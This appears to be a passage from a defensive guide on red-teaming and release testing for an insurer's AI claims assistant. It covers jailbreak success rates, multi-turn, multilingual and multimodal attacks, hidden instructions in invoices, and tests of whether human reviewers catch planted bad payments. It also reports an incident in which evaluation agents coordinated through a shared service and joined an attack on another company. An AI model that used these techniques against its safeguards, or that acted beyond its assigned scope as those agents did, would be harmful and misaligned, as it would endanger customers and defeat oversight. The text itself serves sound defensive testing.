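Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remained in newer ones. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attacker could change tactics during the conversation, for example by adopting a persona or reframing a request after a refusal. The table shows the attack success rates for some of the models.

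| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally resistant in single-turn tests, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation, a difference a buyer would miss by looking only at the single-turn results. One setting also made a large difference to Grok, so the insurer should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the model's settings.

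The figures are for models tested without the instructions and filters of a finished product, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Cisco also chose many prompts because they were difficult. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used separate sets of attacks, which may partly explain why Nova 2 Lite did better in the multi-turn test. *MultiBreak* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it used the same harmful goals in both kinds of test. Prompts that looked harmless on their own worked as attacks in sequence, and more turns led to more successful attacks.

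A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. The insurer therefore needs to record the test conditions of its 20 long conversations as well as the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the main conditions: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals such as a filter's verdict, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task.

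### Languages, images, audio and files

A filter that works on typed English may fail on other languages, images or audio. Under AIS-09, the AICM's control on input validation, auditors confirm that red-team exercises include multilingual and multimodal attacks.

The insurer's testers take attacks that the system blocks in English and translate them into the other languages customers use. A fluent speaker checks each translation, because a garbled request may fail for reasons unrelated to security. The testers also switch languages partway through a conversation. Conley and Chang cite a 2025 study of multilingual, multi-turn attacks that found 71 per cent greater vulnerability after five turns than after one. That figure measures the effect of conversation length, so it does not show how much language mattered.

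For other formats, testers send the same request by every route the product accepts. They can type it, photograph it on a note beside the damaged carpet, put it in the photo's caption data, and place it on a hidden sheet of a spreadsheet. If the insurer later accepts voice messages, testers can record it with background noise and in different accents. Each time, they check whether the request reached the model. They also split the request between the photo and the message, because a filter that examines each separately could miss it. Russinovich and colleagues showed that Crescendo can also jailbreak multimodal models.

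### Misuse simulation

The auditors' checks for AIS-05 include "misuse simulation", or trying to do harm with the product's normal functions. Testers list these functions and ask who could gain from each one. The claims assistant explains policies, looks up claim files and makes payments, so its abuse cases involve fraud and privacy. A ready-made attack set may focus on other subjects. In Conley and Chang's single-turn tests, for example, the content types with the highest success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

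Testers use ordinary customer accounts on a copy of the system, with no special access. They record the harm each conversation causes, because revealing a stranger's address, even politely, is much worse than a rude refusal.

To test whether the assistant coaches users in making false insurance claims, the testers write 50 fictional claims for excluded damage. Over several turns, they ask the assistant which causes the policy covers, which descriptions lead to rejection, and how to reword the claim. They submit each claim with and without this help. They also submit a version written with help from a general-purpose chatbot that has only the published policy.

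| Help with the claim | Claims paid |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 50 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 18 of 50 |
| Claims assistant | 21 of 50 |

Most of the increase would happen even if the insurer's assistant refused to help. OWASP likewise tells testers to consider how easily a user could find harmful content elsewhere. The insurer would therefore gain more from better checks on claims than from blocking questions about cover, which honest customers also ask. But if the assistant reveals the fraud threshold in the transcripts, the insurer has a separate problem to fix.

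**Extracting another customer's details.** The tester logs in as one fictional customer and poses as the former husband of another. He knows her name and address, says he is handling her claim, and asks when the money will arrive. If the access rules work, her file never enters the model's input, so even a successful jailbreak can't reveal it. The tester records every fact the assistant gives him that he did not already know. He then repeats the conversation with a name that isn't in the system. If the assistant answers "I can't discuss that claim" for her name and "I can't find that person" for the other, it has revealed that she is a customer. This test would fill the coverage matrix's cell for disclosure through the chat window, which is marked "untested".

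The testers ask the assistant to confirm in writing that an insurance policy covers gradual damp, which the policy excludes. In 200 conversations they ask plainly. In another 200 they keep up the pressure for 15 turns, claim that a handler has already agreed, and demand a one-word answer. A claims specialist compares the answers with the policy and finds 3 false promises in the plain conversations and 46 in the pressured ones. For each false promise, the testers record how much a customer might spend because they relied on it.

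### Testing human approval

The insurer requires a handler to approve larger payments, but this protects it only if handlers notice a bad request among many good ones. Testers can measure this by planting bad requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and treats missed ones as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has declined. At the insurer, the test could go like this:

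1. Prepare requests with a known fault, such as an account number that does not belong to the customer. Include some faults that appear only in the claim's history, such as a second payment for a settled claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.
2. Add them to the handlers' normal queue, with a block that stops the money if someone approves. Handlers should know that such tests happen, but not when.
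3. Vary the number of requests per day while keeping the share of bad ones constant. Otherwise the testers can't tell whether handlers missed them because of the workload or because bad requests had become rarer.
4. Count the good requests that handlers refuse as well as the bad ones they catch, since a handler who refused everything would catch every fault.
5. Repeat the test with urgent or confusing requests, which OWASP suggests as ways to get past human oversight.

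With one bad request in every 40, the results might be:

| Requests per handler per day | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 of 24 | 2% |
| 120 | 17 of 24 | 2% |
| 240 | 11 of 24 | 1% |

A fraudster could exploit this pattern by filing after a storm, when the queue is longest. The insurer could limit each handler's daily queue or raise the threshold at which a payment needs approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the output, so the insurer should also check handlers' incentives and avoid paying a bonus for closing claims quickly.

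Evidence from hospitals supports the concern about volume. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Large numbers of false or unhelpful alerts overwhelmed staff, some of whom began to ignore alarms. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes: too much work and repeated exposure to the same alert. The insurer's testers could separate these causes by comparing a long queue of varied requests with an equally long queue of nearly identical ones.

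Similar problems occur with AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear. These figures don't give a failure rate because incident reports cannot show how often reviewers prevented harm.

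*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people approve an AI assistant's requests to go beyond its assigned task. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which were out of scope. Participants who had to review every action allowed 96 of 238 out-of-scope requests, or 40 per cent. Another group set rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope requests that reached them.

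Reducing the number of prompts therefore did not make people more careful in this experiment. However, the groups also made decisions in different ways and did not all see the same requests, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of volume. Some requests were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed. An insurer's trained handlers might do better, but only a test with their own queue would show by how much.

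### Security finding or quality defect

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

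The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, because the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even when another company supplies the agent.

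If the claims assistant wrongly promises cover, the insurer has to decide whether the security team should handle it. It could be treated as a security finding because a false promise can cost as much as a fraudulent payment, and people can provoke one deliberately. But Moffatt did not attack anything, and a security team can do little about ambiguous policy text. Filing every wrong answer as a security finding would also make attacks harder to spot among ordinary mistakes.

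A workable rule is that a wrong answer is a security finding if deliberate manipulation causes it or makes it clearly more frequent, and a quality defect if honest questions produce it just as often. By this rule, Air Canada's error and the insurer's 3 false promises in 200 plain conversations are quality defects, while the increase to 46 under pressure is a security finding. If someone plants a letter in the retrieval store and it leads to a false promise to another customer, that is also a security finding, even though the customer asked an honest question.

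A weakness of the rule is that people can deliberately ask a plain question once they learn that it produces a valuable wrong answer. Someone who knows the answer is false would have trouble showing reasonable reliance, which Moffatt had to prove, but the insurer may be unable to prove that the person knew. The insurer should therefore correct such an answer as urgently as a security flaw of the same cost, and a serious quality defect should be grounds for stopping a release.

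## Acceptance criteria and the measurement of failure rates

The insurer needs acceptance criteria to decide whether a finding should stop a release. These are conditions, set in advance, that a new system, upgrade or version must meet. AIS-05 requires them but does not specify what they should contain. Under AIS-03, which covers security metrics, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to review how metrics affect deployment decisions, so the insurer needs to use the metrics it collects when making those decisions.

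For a language model, the acceptance criterion "no vulnerabilities found" favours the team that tests least, because an attack may work only some of the time. Suppose an attack on the claims assistant works once in 100 attempts on average. A tester who tries it ten times has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, while one who tries it 500 times has a chance of less than 1 per cent. The criterion can work for a flaw such as a missing login check, which fails every time someone tries it.

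### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little unless the report states what was counted. If five testers each prepare 20 invoices with hidden instructions and upload every invoice ten times, the rate could be calculated over 1,000 uploads, 100 invoices or five testers.

| Unit | Successes | Rate |
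|---|---|---|
| Attempt (one upload) | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Attack (one invoice, uploaded ten times) | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Attacker (one tester with 20 invoices) | 4 of 5 | 80% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing failure rates measured in different units can mislead. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a new jailbreaking method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The new method had 392 answers to choose from for each harmful request, and the older one had one. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 per cent of the time.

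A supplier's figures may have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2. The report lists harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. It does not give the number of harmful answers, so a reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not per answer. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one measurement of this kind with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

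### How much a clean test shows

If all of n independent attempts fail, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
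| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 50 trials without a failure, the insurer can say that the failure rate is probably below 5.8 per cent. If the rate were higher, a test of 50 trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. For large tests, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies such a rule to an AI evaluation tool. The researchers set a tolerance of 20 per cent in advance and saw no false results among 20 components. They accepted the tool because the upper limit on the rate of false results, 13.9 per cent, was below the tolerance, but they explicitly did not conclude that it makes no false findings.

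The usual formula for error bars, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n), does not work here because its margin is zero when the observed rate is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They consider the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which gives the bounds in the table, too cautious, but that caution is acceptable in a release decision.

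Requiring zero successes also blocks some good versions. A version with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a success. The insurer could instead run 473 trials and allow one success, which also keeps the upper bound below 1 per cent and raises that version's chance of passing to 92 per cent. The insurer must choose the rule before the test, because extending a failed test from 299 trials to 473 gives a weak version a second chance to pass.

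### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If an insurer blocks an account after ten suspicious uploads, the chance of a success from that account is under 10 per cent. An acceptance criterion that sets a maximum success rate per attempt should therefore also limit the number of attempts.

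The formula uses the chance that a particular attack succeeds, and an average over many attacks can mislead. Suppose two versions of the assistant both have an average attack success rate of 1 per cent over 100 attacks. In version A, every attack works 1 per cent of the time. In version B, one attack always works and the other 99 never do. Someone who tries each attack once has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against version A and is certain to succeed against version B. Someone who picks one attack at random and tries it 100 times still has a 63 per cent chance against version A, but only a 1 per cent chance against version B.

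In practice, success rates also vary between attacks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on models from 2024, using 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each request separately, but for most of the models the average success rate rose more slowly than a single value of p would predict, because a few requests had very low chances of success. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised a US government institute's average success rate against an AI agent from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had the same 57 per cent chance, two independent attempts would have given 82 per cent.

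An attack that works every time needs a fix even if the average across attacks is within the limit, so the insurer should keep the result for each attack as well as the average.

### Related trials and adaptive attackers

The bounds above assume that each trial provides new information. Repeated uploads of one invoice, or new wordings of one trick, provide less. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

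effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each related group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The insurer's coverage matrix has 200 injection attempts with ten runs each, or 2,000 runs. If the attempts use only five methods, each group contains 400 runs. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 49 independent trials, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.15 to about 6 per cent. Kaur calls this substitution a rough guide and recommends also reporting a bound from a model of the dependence. A clean test has no successful injections from which to estimate ρ, so the insurer would have to take it from an earlier version's failures or assume a cautious value.

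Running the same attacks more times cannot fully solve this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. NIST, which published the work, notes that the uncertainty is larger for the wider population, and that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Fraudsters will write their own invoices, so the insurer needs an estimate for the wider population.

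The calculation does not hold for an adaptive attacker, because the bound applies only to attempts chosen in the same way as those in the test. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the last, has completed only one trial. A second trial would need a different tester who starts afresh.

A few such campaigns can still be strong evidence if the insurer knows how good the testers are. It can measure this by giving them a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant and a well-defended one. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks weak systems in 90 per cent of campaigns and sound ones in 10 per cent. If that team tests a new version, it is nine times as likely to fail when the system is sound as when it is weak. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent. But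 if the team also breaks sound systems in 85 per cent of campaigns, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a sound system as against a weak one.

### Errors by automated judges

A language model that judges test results, such as whether the assistant falsely promised cover, has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from medical screening:

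true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the insurer improves the assistant's instructions and runs 1,000 conversations in which testers press for a promise of cover. The judge flags 40, or 4 per cent. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent:

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2.3 per cent

There were therefore about 23 real false promises. The judge caught roughly 20 of them and wrongly flagged about 20 harmless conversations.

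The insurer has to estimate the judge's error rates from conversations that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 conversations that contain false promises and 500 harmless ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 4.3 per cent. Extra labels are most useful on harmless conversations, which are so numerous that a small change in specificity changes the result substantially.

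The correction can give a negative rate when the judge flags few conversations, as it would if the same judge flagged only 1 per cent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative, and one estimate of specificity was based on three labels. In such cases, people should read all the flagged conversations and a sample of the others.

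Judges can also be much worse on attacks than on ordinary text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it in only 1,437 cases. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. People labelled only flagged answers, so the labels are of little use for estimating how many harmful answers the first judge missed. False alarms particularly inflated the measured success of attacks that generate many answers and keep the most harmful one. Even a judge with 98 per cent specificity will wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 87 per cent of the time.

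### From harm to thresholds

The tolerable success rate depends on how much harm a success does, how often attackers will try, and whether anyone can undo the damage. For financial losses, a simple calculation gives a starting point:

threshold = tolerable yearly loss ÷ (attempts per year × loss per success)

Suppose the insurer expects 2,000 hostile invoices a year, could lose up to 500 euros on each, and will tolerate a total loss of 10,000 euros. The threshold is 10,000 ÷ (2,000 × 500), or 1 per cent. The number of hostile invoices is a guess, so the insurer should use a high estimate. If the insurer delayed payments by a day and stopped half of the wrongful ones in time, the average loss per successful attack would halve and the threshold would rise to 2 per cent. OWASP likewise considers irreversibility when rating the severity of findings about agents, along with how much an agent can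 do on its own and whether the effect persists between sessions.

Disclosure of a claim file to a stranger cannot be undone. If one disclosure costs 100,000 euros, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.005 per cent, and it would take about 60,000 clean independent trials to show that the rate is lower. Kaur reaches a similar limit by considering a regulator that starts with even odds that the system is unsafe and treats a wrongly approved release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1 per cent from one half as large, and 92,097 to do the same at 0.01 per cent. For harms too rare to test at a feasible scale, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence.

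The insurer gets that evidence from ordinary code. It should turn its most serious requirements into conditions that must always hold, and enforce those conditions outside the model. One violation then blocks the release, however many trials went well. Testers check these conditions with forged tool calls and direct searches of the retrieval store, and developers review the code. "The assistant never makes a false promise" should not be one of these conditions, because no code can guarantee it.

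The insurer's criteria might look like this:

| Requirement | Kind | A version passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No passage from another customer's file reaches the model | Must always hold | No test finds a violation |
| Automatic payments never exceed 500 euros per claim | Must always hold | No test finds a violation |
| Hidden instructions rarely cause a wrongful payment within the limit | Tolerated rate per upload | 299 different attacks cause no payment |
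| Pressure rarely produces a false promise of cover | Tolerated rate per conversation | The upper bound is below 5%, after correction for judge error |
| The fraud classifier catches altered false claims | Minimum rate per claim | The lower bound is above 50% |
| The filter rarely rejects honest invoices | Tolerated rate per invoice | The upper bound is below 3% |

The insurer's 200 injection attempts are too few for the third row, because even if none succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 per cent. The insurer has to add about 100 attacks that differ in method as well as wording, or accept a higher threshold. The final row prevents the team from meeting the other criteria with a filter that rejects almost everything. The table leaves out campaigns by skilled testers, for which the insurer should set the length and the testers' access in advance.

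### Comparing versions

AIS-05 also applies to upgrades, so the insurer needs to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. It should run the same attacks against both and compare the results attack by attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks work on the old version and 30 of 1,000 work on the new one. If each version faced a different set of attacks, two equally vulnerable versions would show a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. Now suppose both versions faced the same set, and 15 attacks worked on both, 5 only on the old version and 15 only on the new one. Two equally vulnerable versions would show a split at least this uneven only about 4 per cent of the time.

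Small improvements are hard to demonstrate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A new version should also meet the fixed acceptance criteria, because small, undetected declines in security can add up over several versions.

Judge errors can make two systems appear different when they are not. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system's answers. Correcting both results with one set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which this correction identified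 the wrong model as better with high confidence. That test used exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. The insurer should therefore label a sample of answers from each version.

### Waivers

A waiver is a signed decision to release a version that misses a criterion. AIS-05 does not mention waivers, but auditors of secure development under AIS-04 check whether a firm documents exceptions to industry practice. For audit findings, the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines recommend named owners and a procedure for escalating serious problems. Both would suit waivers too.

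The person who signs a waiver should be responsible for the possible loss and have no stake in meeting the release date. At the insurer, the head of claims could sign for expected losses up to the tolerated 10,000 euros a year and a board member for anything higher, but the project manager should not sign in either case. Each waiver needs the measured failure rate with its upper bound, the reason for releasing anyway, any temporary safeguard, an owner for the fix and an expiry date.

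Suppose 2 of the 299 attacks cause a wrongful payment. The observed rate is 0.7 per cent, but the upper bound is about 2.1 per cent, which could mean a loss of 21,000 euros a year. The head of claims could approve the release for 60 days if the developers lower the automatic payment limit to 200 euros, which would reduce the possible loss to 8,400 euros a year.

Nobody should be able to waive a condition that must always hold. If the insurer decides that a limit of 500 euros per claim is too low, it should change the limit through its normal strategy approval process and test the new one.

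### Tuning to the test

A common objection to numeric thresholds is that teams will aim to meet the number rather than improve security. The insurer's engineers could write a filter rule for each of the 299 attacks and get a perfect score without making the assistant much safer. They could also rerun a failed test until it passed. A version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single run, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten runs.

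To prevent this, the insurer should record every run and require a change to the system before a retest. It also needs held-out attacks, written by other people and kept from the engineers. If none of the 299 known attacks succeed but 9 of 150 held-out attacks do, the team has probably tuned the system to the known set. Kaur recommends reporting this gap and having independent bodies maintain the held-out attacks. Once engineers have seen a held-out attack, the testers should move it to the known set and write a replacement.

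Held-out attacks also become outdated. NIST argues that security evaluations must keep changing because attackers do, and it recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences. These remedies cost money, and a small firm may be able to afford only a few dozen new attacks per release. Even so, a threshold with some protection against tuning is better than none, because without one the decision is left to people under pressure to launch.

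## When tests run and what happens to the findings

A change to the model, its instructions or its data can make a test result out of date, so the insurer has to decide what triggers a new test. It also has to decide what its staff do when a test finds a weakness.

### Continuous testing

In continuous testing, every change that could affect a system's security automatically starts the relevant tests, and the change goes ahead only if they pass.

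Frequent scans run on a fixed schedule rather than whenever a system changes. If the insurer scans its servers at 2 a.m. every day and releases a new payment tool at 9 a.m., customers will be able to use it for 17 hours before the next scan. That scan will also look for the same known flaws as the previous one, regardless of what the new tool does.

Monitoring the live system can reveal an attack that no tester thought of, but only after someone has tried it on real customers' data. A month with no detected attacks may simply mean that nobody attacked. Monitoring is still a useful source of new tests. For AIS-05, the Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to monitor running AI systems and start additional tests when they see anomalies or new threats. If 30 invoices with white text on a white background arrive in one week, the insurer's testers should try that method the same day.

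### Changes that should start a test

| Change | Example at the insurer | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A new version of the payment check | Static analysis, forged tool calls |
| Prompt | One more sentence in the standing instructions | Injection attempts, pressured conversations |
| Model version | A move to the provider's next model | All release tests |
| Tool | A tool that emails customers | Forged calls to the tool, attempts to send data out |
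| Permission | A payment limit of 800 euros instead of 500 | Forged calls around the new limit, and a new calculation of the tolerable success rate |
| Training data | A retraining of the fraud classifier | Altered claims, comparison on verified claims |
| Retrieval source | Brokers' emails join the document store | Searches under different accounts, planted documents |
| Supplier update | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | A daily probe, then all release tests |

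Many pipelines start tests only when a developer commits code. Changes to prompts and permissions often go untested, because staff make them in a settings page or a database. The insurer can keep its standing instructions and payment limits in the same repository as its code, so that committing a change to them also starts the tests.

If the provider replaces the model without telling the insurer, the insurer's code still sends the same request to the same address, so the pipeline does not run any tests. The latest test report then describes a model that no longer answers customers.

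Test results can change greatly when the model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks whose planted text imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer cannot assume that the next model change will also be an improvement. The value of a defence also depends on the model it is used with. When Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, it cut their search attack's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100 to 99 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

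If the provider offers fixed, dated versions, the insurer should request one by name and ask for notice before it expires. The provider can still change the filters around the model or route some requests to another one, so the insurer can also send the same 100 injection attempts every night, with an alarm that starts the full release tests if too many succeed. Suppose two attempts normally succeed, and seven or more successes set off the alarm. If the attempts are independent, chance alone will cause one or two false alarms a year, and a rise in the success rate to 10 per cent has an 88 per cent chance of setting off the alarm on the first night.

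### Three tiers of tests

The insurer can't run every test after every change, so it sorts them by how long they take and what they control.

| Tier | When it runs | Contents | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change tests | After every change | Static analysis, 80 forged tool calls, searches under two customers' accounts | 10 minutes | Whether the change joins the next version |
| Release tests | Before every release, and after a retraining or a supplier's update | 299 known injection attacks, held-out attacks, pressured conversations, altered claims, honest invoices | 6 hours | Whether the version meets the acceptance criteria and goes live |
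| Expert tests | Every quarter, and after a major change such as a new tool | Attacks by skilled people who know how the defences work | 5 to 10 days | Whether a feature stays, gets tighter limits or goes |

The tests that use forged tool calls move from every release to every change because they need no model and take seconds. All the tests run on each change give the same result every time they run on the same version. If the insurer added 50 injection attempts to them, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and blocked a change after any success, about 40 per cent of harmless changes would fail. Developers would soon get used to rerunning failed tests.

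An urgent security fix may not be able to wait six hours. The insurer could deploy it after only the change tests, run the release tests the same day, and go back to the old version if they fail. The strategy should say who may authorise this. Slower work, such as the yearly poisoning drill, has its own schedule.

### Automated tools, AI agents and human testers

An automated tool sends prepared attacks or varies them by fixed rules. An AI agent chooses its next step based on the result of the last one. Human testers can use both and also question what they should be testing for.

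Several recent studies compare people with automated attackers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts to solve 30 security puzzles built around language models. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the puzzle platform. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a model to attack other models and tried it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the human contestants in their own competition. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. The network resembles the ordinary servers around an AI application, though it is not an AI application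 itself.

| Comparison | Automated attackers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues: share of attempted puzzles that users solved | 69.5% with some automation | 47.6% by hand |
| OpenAI: scenarios broken, with GPT-5.1 as the target | 84% | 13% |
| Nasr and colleagues: 29 scenarios | 69% | 75% for the best individual, 100% for all participants together |
| Lin and colleagues: valid findings in about ten hours | 9 for the best agent | 3 to 13 each |

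The puzzle results probably exaggerate the benefit of automation. People who can program an attack are likely to be better attackers anyway. The researchers' first rule also classed sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, which would include many users who quickly gave up. On some puzzles that needed creativity, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

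OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, could try its attacks on the target and revise them before submitting one. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single attack without practice. OpenAI also reserves GPT-Red for internal work, so the insurer can't use it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

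People and machines tend to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) credits people with attacks over many turns, requests phrased in the past tense, and requests split into harmless-looking pieces, none of which emerged naturally from automated methods. People often miss unnatural strings of text that algorithms with access to a model's parameters can find. This division has since shifted, as an early version of GPT-Red discovered on its own the attack of imitating a model's reasoning.

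On the university network, the professionals and the AI agents also found different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. The best agent, ARTEMIS, missed this route because it handled graphical pages badly. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server, which none of the professionals managed because their browsers would not load the server's page. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals. In its better version, 18 per cent of its reports were invalid, and in its cheaper version 45 per cent were, while eight of the professionals submitted no invalid reports.

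In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare 18 dollars an hour for ARTEMIS with 60 for a professional, but the 18-dollar version outscored only half the professionals. The version that came second overall cost 59 dollars an hour. Both used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks.

Most weaknesses in the university network were each found by only one or two of the professionals. The insurer may therefore learn more from its expert tests if three people with different backgrounds work for three days each than if one person works for nine. It can use automated tools in the change tests and add AI agents to the release tests, as long as a person checks what the agents report.

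Attacks that people discover can then become automated tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) did this with the results of a public competition. The researchers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, for a reusable set of 2,679. They published the testing software but only a subset of the attack texts, which makes it harder for developers to tune a system to the test.

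### Protecting the test environment

The insurer's test copy contains working attacks, details of unfixed weaknesses and accounts with access to other systems, so it would be almost as useful to a thief as the live system. AI agents add another risk because they may go beyond their assigned target. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through a shared service and joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

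Separate machines are therefore not enough if the agents on them can reach the same service. Isolation has to cover everything an agent can contact, including services that only supply software. Credentials inside the test environment should also not work outside it, in case they are stolen. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends replacing permanent privileges with "just in time" access, which lasts only as long as a task requires. At the insurer, the key to the simulated bank could expire two hours after a test begins.

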